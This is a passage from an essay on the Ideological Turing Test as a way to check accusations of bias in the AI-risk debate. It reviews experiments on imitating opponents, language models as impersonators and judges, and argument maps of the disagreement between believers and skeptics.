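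GreaterWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* lists two posts that disagree about whether steelmanning or passing such a test is the more important skill. Rob Bensinger called steelmanning "niche" in the title of his 2022 post, and Zack Davis applied the same word to passing the test in his 2024 reply. The answer depends on what one wants to know. Someone asking whether AI is dangerous should look for the strongest argument, whoever thought of it. But judging whether believers are biased requires examining their own reasons, and a steelman may contain none of them.

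Debaters may worry that they will lose support if they state the other side's case fairly. Younis had participants read exchanges about charitable giving, and the participants found speakers who misrepresented an opponent less trustworthy and less reasonable. However, he also describes a 2009 experiment by George Bizer and colleagues in which misrepresentation helped a fictitious political candidate only among people who thought he was running in a distant state. A caricature of believers in AI risk, or of skeptics, may likewise work best on people who don't care much about AI.

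### Why an accuser should be able to pass

Anyone who says that only bias could explain a belief implies that there are no good reasons for it, but he can't have ruled out reasons he has never heard. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist David Friedman recalls a stranger at Harvard in 1964 who asked how he could support Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. On each issue, Friedman gave an argument that was clearly new to the stranger, who had no immediate answer. The stranger finally asked whether Friedman was defending these positions as a joke. He found it easier to doubt Friedman's sincerity than to accept that an intelligent person believed such things.

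An accuser who fails the test could still be right. Supran and colleagues could show that Exxon's leaders had contradicted the company's scientists without being able to write a good speech for Exxon. The test is most relevant to accusations such as "denial" and "hysteria", which imply that the other side has no good reasons.

Passing answers the objection that the accuser doesn't know what he is talking about, but it doesn't prove the accusation. Caplan goes further and calls the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". Researchers have since tested whether people can pass and whether those who pass are more open-minded.

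### How well people imitate their opponents

For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of three British disputes. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writers were on. A reason written for the opposing side passed if a rater who held that view agreed with it at least as much as such raters agreed with genuine reasons on average, with the average rounded to the nearest point.

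| Writer | Pretending to be | Agreement with imitations | Agreement with genuine reasons | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Non-vegan | 4.46 | 4.49 | 71% |
| Non-vegan | Vegan | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | Against | 5.00 | 5.57 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | For | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% |
| For Brexit | Against | 4.88 | 5.12 | 64% |
| Against Brexit | For | 4.97 | 5.23 | 66% |

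The baseline made a large difference. When Brand and colleagues counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree" as a pass, 32 percent of the vegans' imitations passed, compared with 71 percent of the non-vegans'. This gap arose because non-vegans gave lukewarm ratings even to genuine reasons for not being vegan, not because the vegans were worse at the task.

People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents, but the size of the difference also depended on the baseline. By the stricter standard, 70 percent of those who passed on veganism denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who failed. By the standard in the table, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. Most of those who passed by the stricter standard were non-vegans, who probably have less reason to call vegans immoral than vegans have to call them immoral, so the larger gap may be weak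 evidence of open-mindedness. People who said they often read about the subject or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

Brand and colleagues also edited insults out of the imitations. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic". The edits kept the raters focused on the reasons, but also removed clues that would have exposed an impostor in Caplan's chat room.

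The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues ran a test closer to Caplan's, described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and about half were pretending. They could earn a bonus by convincing a majority of readers. The 746 readers, who were paid for correct guesses, did no better than chance at telling real statements from fake ones, even when the statements were supposedly from their own party.

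The impostors passed partly because the readers judged poorly. Readers called too many statements real, even though the fakes differed enough from the real statements for a statistical program to classify about 70 percent correctly. An experimenter could check the judges by including some imitations from people who know almost nothing about the view. If the judges accept those too, passing the test is little evidence that someone understands the view.

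Mike Yeomans got a less encouraging result in *The straw man effect* (2022). He paid American partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, and by Mastroianni's account they did poorly. The results may differ because of the subject or the task, since predicting which arguments are common is harder than writing one plausible statement.

No published experiment seems to have run the test on AI risk. Both camps might do worse than Democrats and Republicans, who have heard each other's slogans for years, while most of Field's respondents barely knew the idea of instrumental convergence. If each camp judged the other's attempts to state its case, the results would directly measure how well skeptics know such ideas, and would also reveal any believers who had never understood the case against them.

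### What a pass leaves open

A commenter on Caplan's post objects that people can parrot an argument without understanding its premises. Language models make this worry more pressing. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), people found debate answers that ChatGPT wrote in imitation of British public figures more authentic than the real answers.

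Live questioning would make mimicry harder. Judges could ask a supposed believer what evidence would lower her estimate of the risk, or ask a supposed skeptic what he made of the Hugging Face incident, and someone who had only memorized a few phrases would struggle to answer. It would also stop people from having a model write their statement, which was hardly possible when Mastroianni collected his data. An accuser needn't find the opposing view persuasive to pass such an interview, because the test is meant to establish only that he knows it.

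Caplan also claims that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. A good objection is that false views can be easy to state too, as when an astronomer explains the flat-earth theory in a minute. If believers and skeptics both passed the test, Caplan's rule would count against both the claim that the chance of extinction is above 10 percent and the claim that it isn't, although one of them must be true. The objection doesn't affect the narrower use of the test, which is to find out whether an accuser knows the view he is explaining away.

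The test also doesn't detect bias in someone who passes. A lobbyist for an AI company might know the believers' arguments very well because he is paid to rebut them. In Mastroianni's experiment, strong partisans imitated the other party as well as moderates did, which counts against Caplan's idea that passing is a symptom of objectivity. Checking whether a skeptic or believer weighs evidence fairly takes other methods, such as scoring forecasts.

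Using language models as judges would cost little, but they are not yet reliable. Mastroianni's team gave 48 of its statements to GPT-4 in May 2024, and it was even more credulous than the human readers. Newer models may judge better, but *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that changing only the contested terms in a political question reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of comparisons for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 percent for three closed ones. A model might therefore judge a statement about AI differently depending on whether the statement used "doom" or "loss of control". Researchers would have to check the model's verdicts against those of real believers and skeptics.

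### Finding the premise in dispute

Someone who can state both cases can also work out where they differ. Koçak and colleagues did this for the podcast guests, using two language models to break down each argument separately and a third to combine the results.

For LeCun and Yampolskiy, the method found seven conflicts, of which three were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
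- whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when there is no second chance

The other four conflicts would disappear if the two men agreed about the first.

A map like this makes an accusation of bias more specific. A critic who thinks LeCun is complacent can say that complacency affects his forecast of gradual progress, which can be checked against what happens. If the complaint is that Yampolskiy is too fearful, the critic can say that fear makes him treat every failure as final, and can look for failures that people might recover from. An accusation of bias explains very little if the critic can't say which premise the bias distorts.

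The map also counts against accusations about values. Few of the root disagreements about extinction concerned values, so saying that skeptics don't care about humanity's future, or that believers don't care about people alive now, doesn't explain most of the dispute. The dispute about AI companions does concern values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, says they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't contest her measurements, but he doubts that a relationship with a machine is worth as much as one with a person, and more data on loneliness wouldn't settle that question.

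Pinker complains that believers pile one dubious premise on another, but the podcast data support this only slightly. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. These averages don't measure how dubious the premises were, but any objection to long chains of premises applies to both camps.

About three-quarters of the speakers' conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, and 42.5 percent of the premises about values were unstated. The models filled in the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent. This charitable reading could hide a real gap in someone's argument or replace a speaker's actual premise with a more sensible one. Two people who checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments had no reservations about 196 of them, but neither was the speaker. The models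 could also have missed hidden values, though the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which opponents questioned each other for weeks, found little conflict over values either.

### Seeing one worldview from inside another

Knowing an opponent's premises may not be enough to state their case if the two sides use the same words differently. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. Some readers had taken "normal" in their earlier essay to mean that AI's effects would be mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that others liked the essay because GPT-5 had disappointed them, and took this as a sign that these readers had not understood it.

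They argue that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. Individuals, companies and governments therefore have many chances to shape what happens. This thesis does not depend on models being weak. Some readers who already agreed with it found it almost tautological and looked for a more specific claim, so evidently even sympathizers can fail to state a view as its holders would.

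The two worldviews also lead people to interpret the same news differently. Suppose a new model solves a famous mathematical problem. Someone who expects capable AI to escape control will think the danger has grown. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view will ask what people have allowed the model to do, and may not be alarmed. The first could easily mistake this reaction for denial, and the second could mistake the first's alarm for panic, although each has reasoned sensibly from what they already believed.

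Debaters often misjudge what their opponents think and how those opponents understand the arguments they hear. Ballantyne calls this the fog of debate, after the fog of war, in which an army knows too little about its enemy. When an argument fails, the speaker may blame the listener's stubbornness without noticing that the listener doesn't hold the premise being attacked. A believer might show rising test scores to someone who already expects AI to improve quickly but thinks deployment will be slow. A skeptic might list a chatbot's mistakes to someone who is worried about much better models. Each could discover the misunderstanding by first trying to state the listener's view and asking what they had got wrong.
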